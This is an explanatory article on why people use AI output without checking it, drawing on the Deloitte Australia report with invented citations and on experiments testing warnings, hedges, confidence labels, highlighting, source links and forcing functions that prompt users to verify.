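# Verification pauses, warning signals and short rule lists for catching unchecked AI output

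## Why does AI output get used without being checked?

Unverified output is text, code or advice from an AI system that someone uses before any person or program has checked it against an independent source or test. Using it is risky because language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible statements that are false or that their source does not support. Lawyers have filed invented court citations, and consultants have sold reports with invented footnotes. Employers, courts and software designers have responded with on-screen marks that show what needs checking, pauses before users accept output, short lists of rules, signed certifications and automatic checks. Whether these measures can work depends partly on why people skip the check. One Australian case shows the reasons in unusual detail because the government released much of the correspondence.

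### The Deloitte Australia report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which the government uses to enforce welfare recipients' obligations. The contract was worth 440,000 Australian dollars (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2025). Deloitte's 237-page final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and papers that do not exist and quoted a Federal Court judge in words that appear nowhere in the court's orders. Deloitte agreed to refund its last instalment (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

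The firm explained the cause in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. Shortly before delivery, the team asked AI tools to complete its source list and draft citations and format them to a style guide. It also had the tools shorten a summary of a court case. Both jobs look clerical, which may be why nobody treated the results as new claims. But completing a citation means supplying facts, such as a title or page number, and a language model can make these up.

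At that moment the team had both its input list and the tool's output list, and comparing them would have exposed any title the tool had added. Deloitte had trained its staff to review AI output against source materials. According to the letter, a review corrected some errors and missed others. Six weeks later, the firm's chief executive gave a harsher account in an apology published as Deloitte (2025), saying that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

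The client also had a chance to catch the errors. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that on 1 July an official sent Deloitte twelve "formatting issues" in the footnotes and references. Nine concerned broken links, so somebody had clicked on the links, and three concerned page numbers. But the citations to the invented books had no web address, so checking links could not expose them. The timetable gave the department until the end of the next day to comment further.

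The error came to light only after publication, when Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, read that a colleague had written a book well outside the colleague's field and knew at once that something was wrong. After the department received a journalist's questions on 22 August, its staff checked the references line by line and marked them "Accurate", "Review required" or "Unable to find". Most of that work was looking things up, which anyone could have done in July.

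On the day of the enquiry, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist pointed out that the report quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. After a fuller review, the firm also rewrote its summary of that case but maintained that its findings and recommendations stood. Its first check had missed an error even under public scrutiny. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) covered similar allegations about a Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

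### Doubting, checking and relying

Deloitte's team accepted output that was wrong, which researchers call overreliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that the word describes an action and not a feeling. A consultant who distrusts a chatbot but pastes in its footnotes anyway has overrelied on it. Underreliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting output that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Someone who refused all AI output would never overrely but would lose every correct answer, so a measure that only makes people trust AI less has not necessarily helped them.

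*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes three things that studies often treat as one. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with another source, which a person can do without finding the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision.

Suppose an employee asks the company chatbot how many days of leave carry over to next year. The chatbot answers ten, but the correct number is five.

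- The employee doubts the figure, has a meeting in two minutes, and books the holiday anyway. Here there is scepticism and reliance, with no verification.
- The employee opens the leave policy but reads last year's version, which allowed ten days. Verification has taken place and has failed, and the employee now relies on the answer with more confidence than before.
- The employee ignores the answer because chatbots are unreliable. There is no reliance, but no verification either, and the employee would have thrown away a correct answer in the same way.
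- A payroll clerk looks up the policy before every entry, out of habit. The clerk verifies without doubting this answer in particular.

Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways a reader may become sceptical of an answer. Something in it may look odd, as the book title did to Rudge, or the reader may know that a whole category of content, such as citations or figures, tends to contain errors. A reader without Rudge's knowledge of the field had to rely on the second, which the department could hardly do. It had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code, but in a letter of 8 September, included in a further release by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), a deputy secretary complained that Deloitte had never told the department that AI had caused the citation errors.

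The distinction also affects how much to trust the research. Nearly every study in the review by Blanchard and colleagues measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly. When an intervention lowers reliance, it is often unclear whether people spotted the errors or just became warier.

### Why people skip the check

Checking costs time, and a rough sum shows when it pays. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

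*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If one citation in fifty is false, a check finds nine in ten of the false ones, and each one missed costs $500, then a check is worth up to $9 of somebody's time. But the person using the output rarely knows how often it is wrong, and they spend their own time checking while much of the loss from an error falls on a client or a patient. As models improve, errors become rarer and skipping the check looks more sensible, although the loss from each error may be as large as ever. Ibrahim and colleagues write that people may also default to the model's output when a task demands more than they can process.

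Fluent writing also makes errors harder to notice. Bad human drafts often have clumsy wording or gaps, but Blanchard and colleagues note that hallucinated answers can be as fluent, confident and coherent as correct ones. A reader who relies on visible signs of trouble may therefore miss the errors. Invented citations are especially problematic because citations normally reassure readers.

People also skip checking because they open a chatbot to finish a job, and judging its accuracy is a separate job that nobody may have given them. Blanchard and colleagues cite research which found that listeners in ordinary conversation seldom assess whether a cooperative speaker is telling the truth unless something prompts them. A general notice that AI can make mistakes is a weak prompt. Smooth interfaces and employers who treat the system as an authority can make checking even less likely, because both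 suggest that it is unnecessary.

### Experiments on "cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how often people accept a wrong answer when nothing prevents them from thinking for themselves. They ran three experiments at the Wharton School, with 1,372 participants in all. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

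Each participant solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants with AI access could open a chat window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and were free to ignore it. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each time with a short, confident explanation.

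In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants opened the chat with the assistant on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its faulty ones. Participants followed the assistant's answer on roughly two in five of all the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, including those where they never opened the chat.

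People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the assistant solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone (77 versus 65 out of 100), and their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of faulty answers rose.

The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is arguably a better measure of the harm than the 79.8%, because the faulty assistant gave the wrong answer that the puzzle already tempts people to give. Some people who "followed" it would have made the same mistake without it.

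Shaw and Nave then varied the conditions:

| Condition | Faulty answers followed, ordinary condition | Faulty answers followed, changed condition |
|---|---|---|
| 30-second limit per puzzle (485 people) | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Payment and feedback together (450 people) | 80.0% | 57.7% |

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles but did not reliably change how often they followed faulty advice. In the pooled data, however, people under time pressure rejected the assistant's wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases, about twelve percentage points less than people without a time limit.

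Payment and feedback had a larger effect. Participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of faulty answers, against 20.0% in the comparison group, and followed slightly more of the correct ones (92.2% against 87.6%). This shows more appropriate reliance on the assistant, not just more distrust. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2% of the puzzles they faced without AI.

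Shaw and Nave always gave payment and feedback together, so it is unclear which one caused the effect. Feedback may be harder to reproduce in an office, because a consultant who submits a false footnote doesn't find out immediately that it is wrong and may never find out.

Half of the assistant's answers were wrong by design, a far higher error rate than most users of current systems meet on simple puzzles. Participants could check an answer only by working it out themselves, whereas Deloitte's staff could have searched a library catalogue. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that the experiments demonstrate the phenomenon cleanly but do not map AI use outside the laboratory, and that deferring to AI can improve judgement. The results are good evidence that people with ample time and ability still accept wrong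 answers, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens at work.

### What people do in real conversations

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, November 2026) examined everyday use in two collections of chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to donate. It covers 368,644 cases in which the assistant made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied to it. The user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these cases and carried on in the rest.

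The rate of questioning varied widely between conversations. Among those with at least five such exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. Heavy questioning was more common in technical help (14.0% of conversations) than in writing tasks (5.2%), perhaps because faulty code, unlike a faulty paragraph, fails when somebody runs it.

The 28.7% figure does not measure how often users verify answers, and it could mislead in either direction. Users who looked the answer up elsewhere and then continued count as accepting it, while those who typed "Are you sure?" count as checking, even though they only asked the system that produced the claim. The figure also leaves out people who copied the answer and left, who may matter most for unverified output. A language model sorted the replies, and one human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its "checking"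 and "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies it missed.

Checking is laborious when an answer mentions "studies" without naming any, because the user has to find them. Biswas and Lin also found language that invokes research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. The true gap is somewhat smaller, because the software that detected this language produced false alarms and the saved records may lack links that users saw on screen.

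### Where an intervention can sit

There are several places to intervene after a model produces an output and before that output takes effect. The point of action is the step at which effects begin, such as sending, filing, merging or ordering. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Place | What the intervention does | How it might have looked at Deloitte |
|---|---|---|
| When the output is displayed | A signal marks what needs checking | The tool highlights each title that was not in the source list |
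| Before acceptance | A cognitive forcing function makes the user do some reasoning first | The consultant writes down which source supports a footnote before seeing the tool's version |
| At the point of action | A verification pause stops the user and asks for a check or a delay | The report cannot go out until a named person confirms having opened every source |
| In written rules | A rule list gives a few specific instructions, each with its occasion; a framework sets out general principles | "Before delivery, look up every cited work in a library catalogue" |
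| In software | A program makes the comparison itself | The program searches for each title and holds back those it cannot find |

Where an intervention is placed limits what it can catch. A title search would have caught the invented books. It would have passed a real article by the legal scholar Terry Carney once Deloitte had corrected the title. The journalist alleged that this article argues against the position it was cited to support. Deloitte rejected that reading, and somebody has to read the article to settle the matter.

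## Which signals tell people that an AI output needs checking?

A signal can only show readers that an output needs checking or, at best, which sentence to check. Readers still have to check it themselves. The most general signal is the same line of small print under every answer. More specific signals depend on an estimate of where the errors are, and that estimate can also be wrong.

### Standing notices

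Chatbots such as ChatGPT show a permanent warning that the system can make mistakes. The warning is the same for every answer, so it gives no information about any particular one. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed evidence. Organisations that use these warnings often undermine them by advertising the tool as reliable or already vetted.

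In a randomised trial covered by the review, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) had medical students use ChatGPT to reason about diagnoses, with or without the standard warning. The warning made no significant difference to how far students followed ChatGPT's advice. Spearing and colleagues (2025), also discussed in the review, tested a stronger message that discredited AI as a source before people saw false AI-generated claims. The message lowered general trust in AI but did not significantly weaken the influence of the specific claims, so people can evidently distrust AI in general and still believe something false it tells them.

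The best result for a notice comes from an online experiment with 400 people. Bo, Wan and Anderson (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 2024) asked each participant to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate how many beans were in the jars in two photographs. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was randomly chosen to be good or bad, and answered again.

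One group saw the plain advice. A second saw it with a sentence urging them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. A third saw it with uncertain words highlighted. The fourth received an "implicit answer", which argued for a solution without stating it, so that readers had to work it out. Bo and colleagues then looked at the cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. On the logic questions they found:

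| Form of the advice | Took the advice when it was right | Rejected the advice when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% |

Only the disclaimer both increased acceptance of right advice and reduced acceptance of wrong advice. People were 1.17 times as likely to accept right advice as wrong advice when the advice was plain, and 1.62 times as likely when it came with the disclaimer. Highlighting and the implicit answer led people to reject more wrong advice, but they also seem to have led people to reject more right advice, though that increase was not statistically significant.

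Blanchard and colleagues omit this exception from their summary of the experiment, and there are reasons not to rely on it much. Bo and colleagues compared this ratio twelve times across the two tasks, and only this comparison was significant, so it could be due to chance. The disclaimer did not reliably improve the ratio on the jar task or the accuracy of the final answers on either task. Participants saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a fixed warning after longer use. They also asked participants not to consult anything outside the experiment, so the disclaimer can only have made people think harder about the advice, not verify it against another source. Participants had also already worked out their own answers, which someone who opens a chatbot to save time has not done.

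### Hedged wording

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" applies to one answer. The model may produce it unprompted, or a developer may add it when some measure of the model's confidence is low.

Readers respond strongly to phrases that express confidence or doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked people answering trivia questions whether they would use a model's answer or look it up. People relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These figures are rough. They are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements for each phrase.

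Knowing what people do when they can look things up is more useful. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resource. Three of the four groups saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them wrong. For two of those groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

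| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | (58.4%) | 74.2% |

The bracketed figure is how often people who never saw the AI's answer gave the same one. First-person hedges reliably improved accuracy, but the smaller gain from general hedges was not statistically significant. Part of the effect probably came from checking, since people in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Hedging only brought accuracy back to roughly that of people who had no AI.

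Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. This isolates the effect of the wording, but it also means that some hedges led people to reject correct answers. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. For general hedges, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong and fell from 94.8% to 83.1% when it was right.

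These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate hedges have to be. Let *q* be the share of hedged answers that are wrong. A first-person hedge improves accuracy overall when

8.4 × *q* > 3.0 × (1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above about 26%. For the general wording the threshold is about 43%. Half the answers in the experiment were wrong, so even random hedges passed. If only one answer in twenty were wrong, random hedges would lower accuracy on the hedged answers by about two percentage points with the first-person wording and about ten with the general one. A system that is usually right therefore has to place its hedges on the answers that are likely to be wrong.

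People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges), which gives companies some reason to prefer a confident tone.

### How well does a model's confidence predict its errors?

The simplest way for developers to estimate a model's confidence is to use the probability it gave each word, or piece of a word, as it wrote. But this measures how predictable the wording was, and a true sentence can be worded unpredictably. If "ruled", "held" and "found" would all fit, each gets a modest probability even though the facts aren't in doubt. The model may also give an invented page number as high a probability as a real one.

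A second way is to ask the model how sure it is, but Kim and colleagues cite several studies which found that models are often overconfident and that the certainty or doubt they express is a poor guide to their accuracy. A third is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning. Semantic entropy, a method of this kind that Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2024, can detect some hallucinations without an outside database. It would not catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

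Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that these methods are promising, but that confidence is still harder to compute reliably for language models than for older systems that made a single prediction. When a usable estimate exists, showing it to people seems to help. In experiments reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that users misjudge what a model knows. Users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers matched the wording of the model's explanations to its internal confidence.

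Readers may still misunderstand an accurate score. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some read the figure as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. One assumed that a very confident system had already checked the answer ("you double-checked, you verified") and that she didn't need to check it again.

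The same team then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a single chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with one of several confidence or source labels or with none. People who saw a high-confidence label rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence label. The gap between right and wrong answers was almost the same (3.77 against 3.62), even though the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. Warren and colleagues measured impressions rather than decisions, and participants could not check anything. But the result suggests that when people cannot judge an answer themselves, a label may influence them about as much as whether the answer is right, which is harmful if the label is wrong.

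### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting particular words shows the reader where to start checking. The results so far are mixed, which may be because studies differ in what readers can do with a marked word.

Bo and colleagues coloured words by the probability the model had given them, with the least likely in red and the next least likely in pink. Participants knew what the colours meant but not how the researchers had chosen the words. On the logic questions, highlighting made people reject more bad advice but did not reliably make them better at choosing between good and bad advice (see the table above). They also spent longer on the advice than people who saw it without highlighting, and rated it as less accurate and less helpful. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

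*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports better results with people choosing cars. In the first experiment, 90 participants used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of sports utility vehicles and find which offered more cargo space for its length. People using the AI tool were faster and about as accurate when its information was right. But for one car, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, the tool tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up when the task required the figure with them down, and many people accepted the mistake. In a second experiment, some participants saw colour-coded highlighting based on the model's confidence. They spotted substantially more of the incorrect information and made more accurate decisions, while most other measures hardly changed.

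When a cargo volume is highlighted as doubtful, the reader can search for that one fact again. A reader has nothing to look up when the doubtful word is part of a logical argument, and Bo and colleagues didn't allow people to look things up anyway. This could explain why highlighting improved decisions in one experiment and mainly made people warier in the other, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

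A field experiment described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* also supports this. Business researchers at the consulting firm Accenture used a company tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI-written text. The highlighting increased accuracy without significantly lengthening the task. Marking omissions is especially useful because a confidence score applies only to words the model has written, so it cannot show that a necessary fact is missing. The participants were professionals doing realistic work, but the experiment covered only one firm and one in-house tool.

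### What happens to the errors a highlighter misses?

Suppose an AI-written report contains 1,000 factual claims, of which 50 are wrong. A highlighter marks 35 of the wrong claims and 95 correct ones, so only 27% of the 130 marked claims are wrong. The other 15 errors are among the 870 unmarked claims, which now look safe.

A tool whose marks are mostly false alarms sounds poor, but it can save a great deal of work. Assume for simplicity that checking a wrong claim always exposes it:

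| Reader | Claims checked | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, checks 130 claims at random | 130 | 6 or 7 | 43 or 44 |
| With highlighter, checks every mark and nothing else | 130 | 35 | 15 |
| With highlighter, checks half the marks and nothing else | 65 | 17 or 18 | 32 or 33 |
| Unaided, checks everything | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |

For the same effort, a reader who checks highlighted claims finds more than five times as many errors as one who checks claims at random. A reader checking at random would have to check 700 claims to find 35 errors. The highlights therefore greatly help someone who would otherwise have checked a tenth of the report or none of it.

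The highlighter may leave careful readers worse off. A person who used to check everything and now checks only the marks goes from missing no errors to missing 15. An expert who would have noticed more than 35 of the 50 errors unaided also does worse if the highlighter leads them to skim the unmarked text. False alarms can do further harm, because a reader who tires of them and checks only half the marks does worse than an unaided reader who catches 18 errors.

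If the reader keeps reading the unmarked text as attentively as before, the highlighter can only help. Someone who would find half of the errors, 25, without the tool would find the 35 marked errors with it, and perhaps seven or eight of the others. This assumes that the unmarked errors are no harder to spot than the rest, which is optimistic for a highlighter based on the model's confidence. It misses errors that the model generated with high confidence, and these may also sound the most natural to a reader.

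It is unclear whether people check unmarked text less carefully when other text is marked as uncertain. Warren's interviewee expected to skip the check when the system was confident. But in the hedging experiment by Kim and colleagues, when the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person hedging group correctly answered 43.6% of the questions, compared with 32.8% in the other hedging group and 33.0% among people who never saw hedges. The study was not designed for this comparison, but its results give no sign that hedges on some answers made the unhedged ones look safer. People may react differently to a tool whose marks have proved useful for months.

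By the rule given earlier, an unmarked claim is worth checking if the chance of an error times the loss it would cause exceeds the price of a check. Suppose each missed error costs $500. Without a highlighter, any claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, so a check is worth up to $25. With one, a check is worth up to about $135 on a marked claim and about $8.60 on an unmarked claim.

If each check costs $20, a reader without the highlighter should still check everything, for $20,000. A reader with the highlighter can check only the marked text for $2,600 and accept $7,500 in losses from the 15 missed errors, for a total of about half as much. If each check costs $5, checking everything costs $5,000, while checking only the marked text costs $8,150 including losses, so even a reader with the highlighter should check everything. In a hospital, where one missed dosage error could cost far more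 than $500, checking unmarked text may be worthwhile even when checks are expensive.

### Explanations and source links

Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers, and increasingly they add links. Both look like help with checking, but they affected people differently in one experiment. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. The answers were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations.

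| What Theta provided | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answer already seemed plausible. The informative comparison is down each column. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is closer to appropriate reliance.

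A fluent explanation is weak evidence that an answer is right, because a language model can write one for either a right or a wrong answer. The researchers made the explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct. But an explanation makes the question seem settled to readers. When Theta was wrong and gave only its answer, people said they would ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time, compared with 27.6% when it added an explanation.

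Someone else wrote the source, so it can contradict the AI's answer. According to Blanchard and colleagues, links and explanations differ because a link makes verification easier, whereas an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. With Theta, 45 participants wrote that they had departed from its answer when the linked pages contradicted it.

However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, and only 45 clicked in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't open them and 19.5% where there were no links. People chose whether to click, so part of the gap may be because more careful participants did. Even when people checked a source in these cases, nearly two thirds of their final answers were wrong, although the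 pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

Links can also reassure people who never open them. Some participants wrote that the presence of sources made Theta more credible. Combining links with an explanation, as many chatbots do, removed most of the links' benefit, and people accepted 76.9% of wrong answers, almost as many as when they saw the answer alone. Designers who want readers to use the sources might therefore show the relevant excerpt next to each claim. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred this to a bare link because it saved them effort, but that does not prove they would catch more errors.

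Explanations helped in one situation, when they contradicted themselves. This happened in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers. For example, one of Theta's explanations put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The result rests on only three questions, and Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random. Looking for contradictions also offers little protection against a more capable model whose wrong answers are consistent.

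Real sources have further weaknesses that the experiment avoided. Some systems invent references, as in the Deloitte report, and a real page may not support the claim beside it. Sources also don't show what the system failed to retrieve. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets food scientists inspect the evidence behind a chatbot's answers. In one example, a user asks why spinach is good for gout, and the system searches its database for gout but fails to recognise spinach as a food. All the evidence on the screen may be accurate, and the only sign of the failure is a missing row in a table. Lee and colleagues observed six researchers with food-science experience using the tool and concluded that readers cannot verify information missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge.

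### Descriptions of where a system fails

A failure description is an advance warning about a mistake that a tool often makes, such as inventing page numbers or confusing two measurements of cargo space. It comes from testing the system on many cases and looking for types of input it handles badly. Unlike the signals so far, it doesn't depend on the particular answer or the model's confidence in it, so it can draw attention to an error that sounds entirely natural.

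Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested such descriptions with AI systems in three domains. According to the review by Blanchard and colleagues, people who received the descriptions detected more of the AI's errors and relied on it more appropriately. The reviewers consider such targeted information more promising than general warnings, but stress that the evidence is limited.

The method takes more work than a standing notice. Someone has to find the pattern first, and users are poorly placed to do so. Blanchard and colleagues cite a field experiment with management consultants which suggests that even experts struggle to identify the tasks AI does badly. A new version of the model may remove the old weakness and add another, so the description also needs retesting after each update. At Deloitte, a warning about completed citations would have helped only if someone had known of the danger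 and told the people formatting the references.

A useful failure description also has to say which kinds of claim the system gets wrong within a risky subject, not just name the subject. Blanchard and colleagues found no experiment that varied the type of content to see whether people scrutinise risky categories more. Warren and colleagues have since compared topics. Their participants rated medical answers as less accurate than gardening or physics answers, but they marked down right and wrong medical answers to a similar degree. This suggests that people who know only that medicine is risky become warier of every medical answer, though the finding is tentative because each topic consisted of a single question.

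## Do people catch more errors when made to think before accepting?

A cognitive forcing function makes users do some reasoning before they can accept an output, so it is harder to ignore than a highlight or a link. It might require them to give their own answer first, or delay the AI's answer by half a minute. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", or explicitly rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

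### Fast and slow thinking

The usual justification for making people think before accepting is dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast, automatic and reliant on shortcuts, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring, so people use it sparingly. The shortcuts usually work well, and experts depend on them too, but they produce predictable mistakes.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this theory to AI advice. They argue that people form a general impression of how competent the system is and rarely evaluate each recommendation and explanation separately. An explanation may strengthen that impression even if nobody follows its reasoning. A forcing function should interrupt this shortcut at the moment of decision. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which such interruptions improved diagnosis more than teaching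 doctors about their biases in advance.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, suggest that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In five studies with 731 participants, overreliance depended on how hard the task and the explanation were and on how much money was at stake. On this account, a forcing function works because once people have had to think about a problem, accepting the AI's answer blindly saves them less effort.

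On either account, forcing functions can only help people who have the means to find the error. However hard Deloitte's consultants thought, they would have had to look up the books to discover that they were invented.

### Four kinds of forcing function

Suppose an insurance clerk uses an AI system that recommends paying or rejecting each claim. A designer could make the clerk think first in several ways:

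- Decide first: the clerk reads the claim and records a decision. Only then does the AI's recommendation appear, and the clerk may change the decision. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A disagreement may also make the clerk curious about the AI's reasons.
- Wait: the recommendation appears after 30 seconds. The designer hopes that the clerk will form a view in the meantime and test the AI's explanation against it.
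- Ask for it: the recommendation stays hidden until the clerk clicks a button. People sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for, and may pay more attention to advice they requested.
- Answer a question: the clerk sees the recommendation but has to answer a question about it before accepting, such as what it assumes about the date of the damage.

These designs differ in how much thinking they require. The clerk can look at a phone during the wait, or click the button immediately. Making the clerk decide first is stricter, but the clerk then does the whole job before getting any help, which removes much of the reason for using AI. For example, a clerk would have to write a 20-page report before seeing the AI's version.

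### The founding experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three designs with photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement that tasted similar but contained less, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one. The photograph gave participants the evidence they needed to catch the mistake.

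The results cover 199 people recruited online, after the researchers excluded 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each participant worked under two randomly chosen conditions, with 12 scored questions in each. In some conditions the AI's advice and explanation appeared at once, with or without a confidence score. In others, participants decided first, waited 30 seconds or clicked to see the advice. There was also a condition without AI. For the choice of which ingredient to remove, the averages were:

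| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, making people think before accepting its answer more than tripled the share of correct choices. People made mistakes other than following the AI about equally often with and without this step (26% and 27%), so they weren't simply rejecting the advice and guessing. But people who had no AI did much better on the same questions. Thinking first recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

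The effect was weaker for the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 3% to 9%, but the drop in overreliance from 30% to 26% was not statistically significant. Across all questions, forcing did not significantly improve any measure of performance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the strict design, in which people decide first, to a simple wait.

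It is also unclear whether forcing worked as the theory predicts. People rated the task about equally difficult with and without forcing (2.84 and 2.86 out of 5), which would be odd if forcing had made them think much harder.

### Who benefits, and who dislikes it?

People differ in how much they enjoy thinking hard. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* defines as a person's willingness to take on demanding thinking that nobody requires of them. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split their participants into a high and a low half:

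| | High: advice at once | High: forcing | Low: advice at once | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice on what to remove | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Would like to use it often (out of 5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

They conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already like thinking, and warn that it could widen the gap between them and people who don't. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. When the AI was wrong, both halves of the participants became much better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 percentage points. Only the half who like thinking more did significantly better on the full task and overrelied significantly less on the AI, but an effect that is significant in one group and not in the other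 may still be the same size in both.

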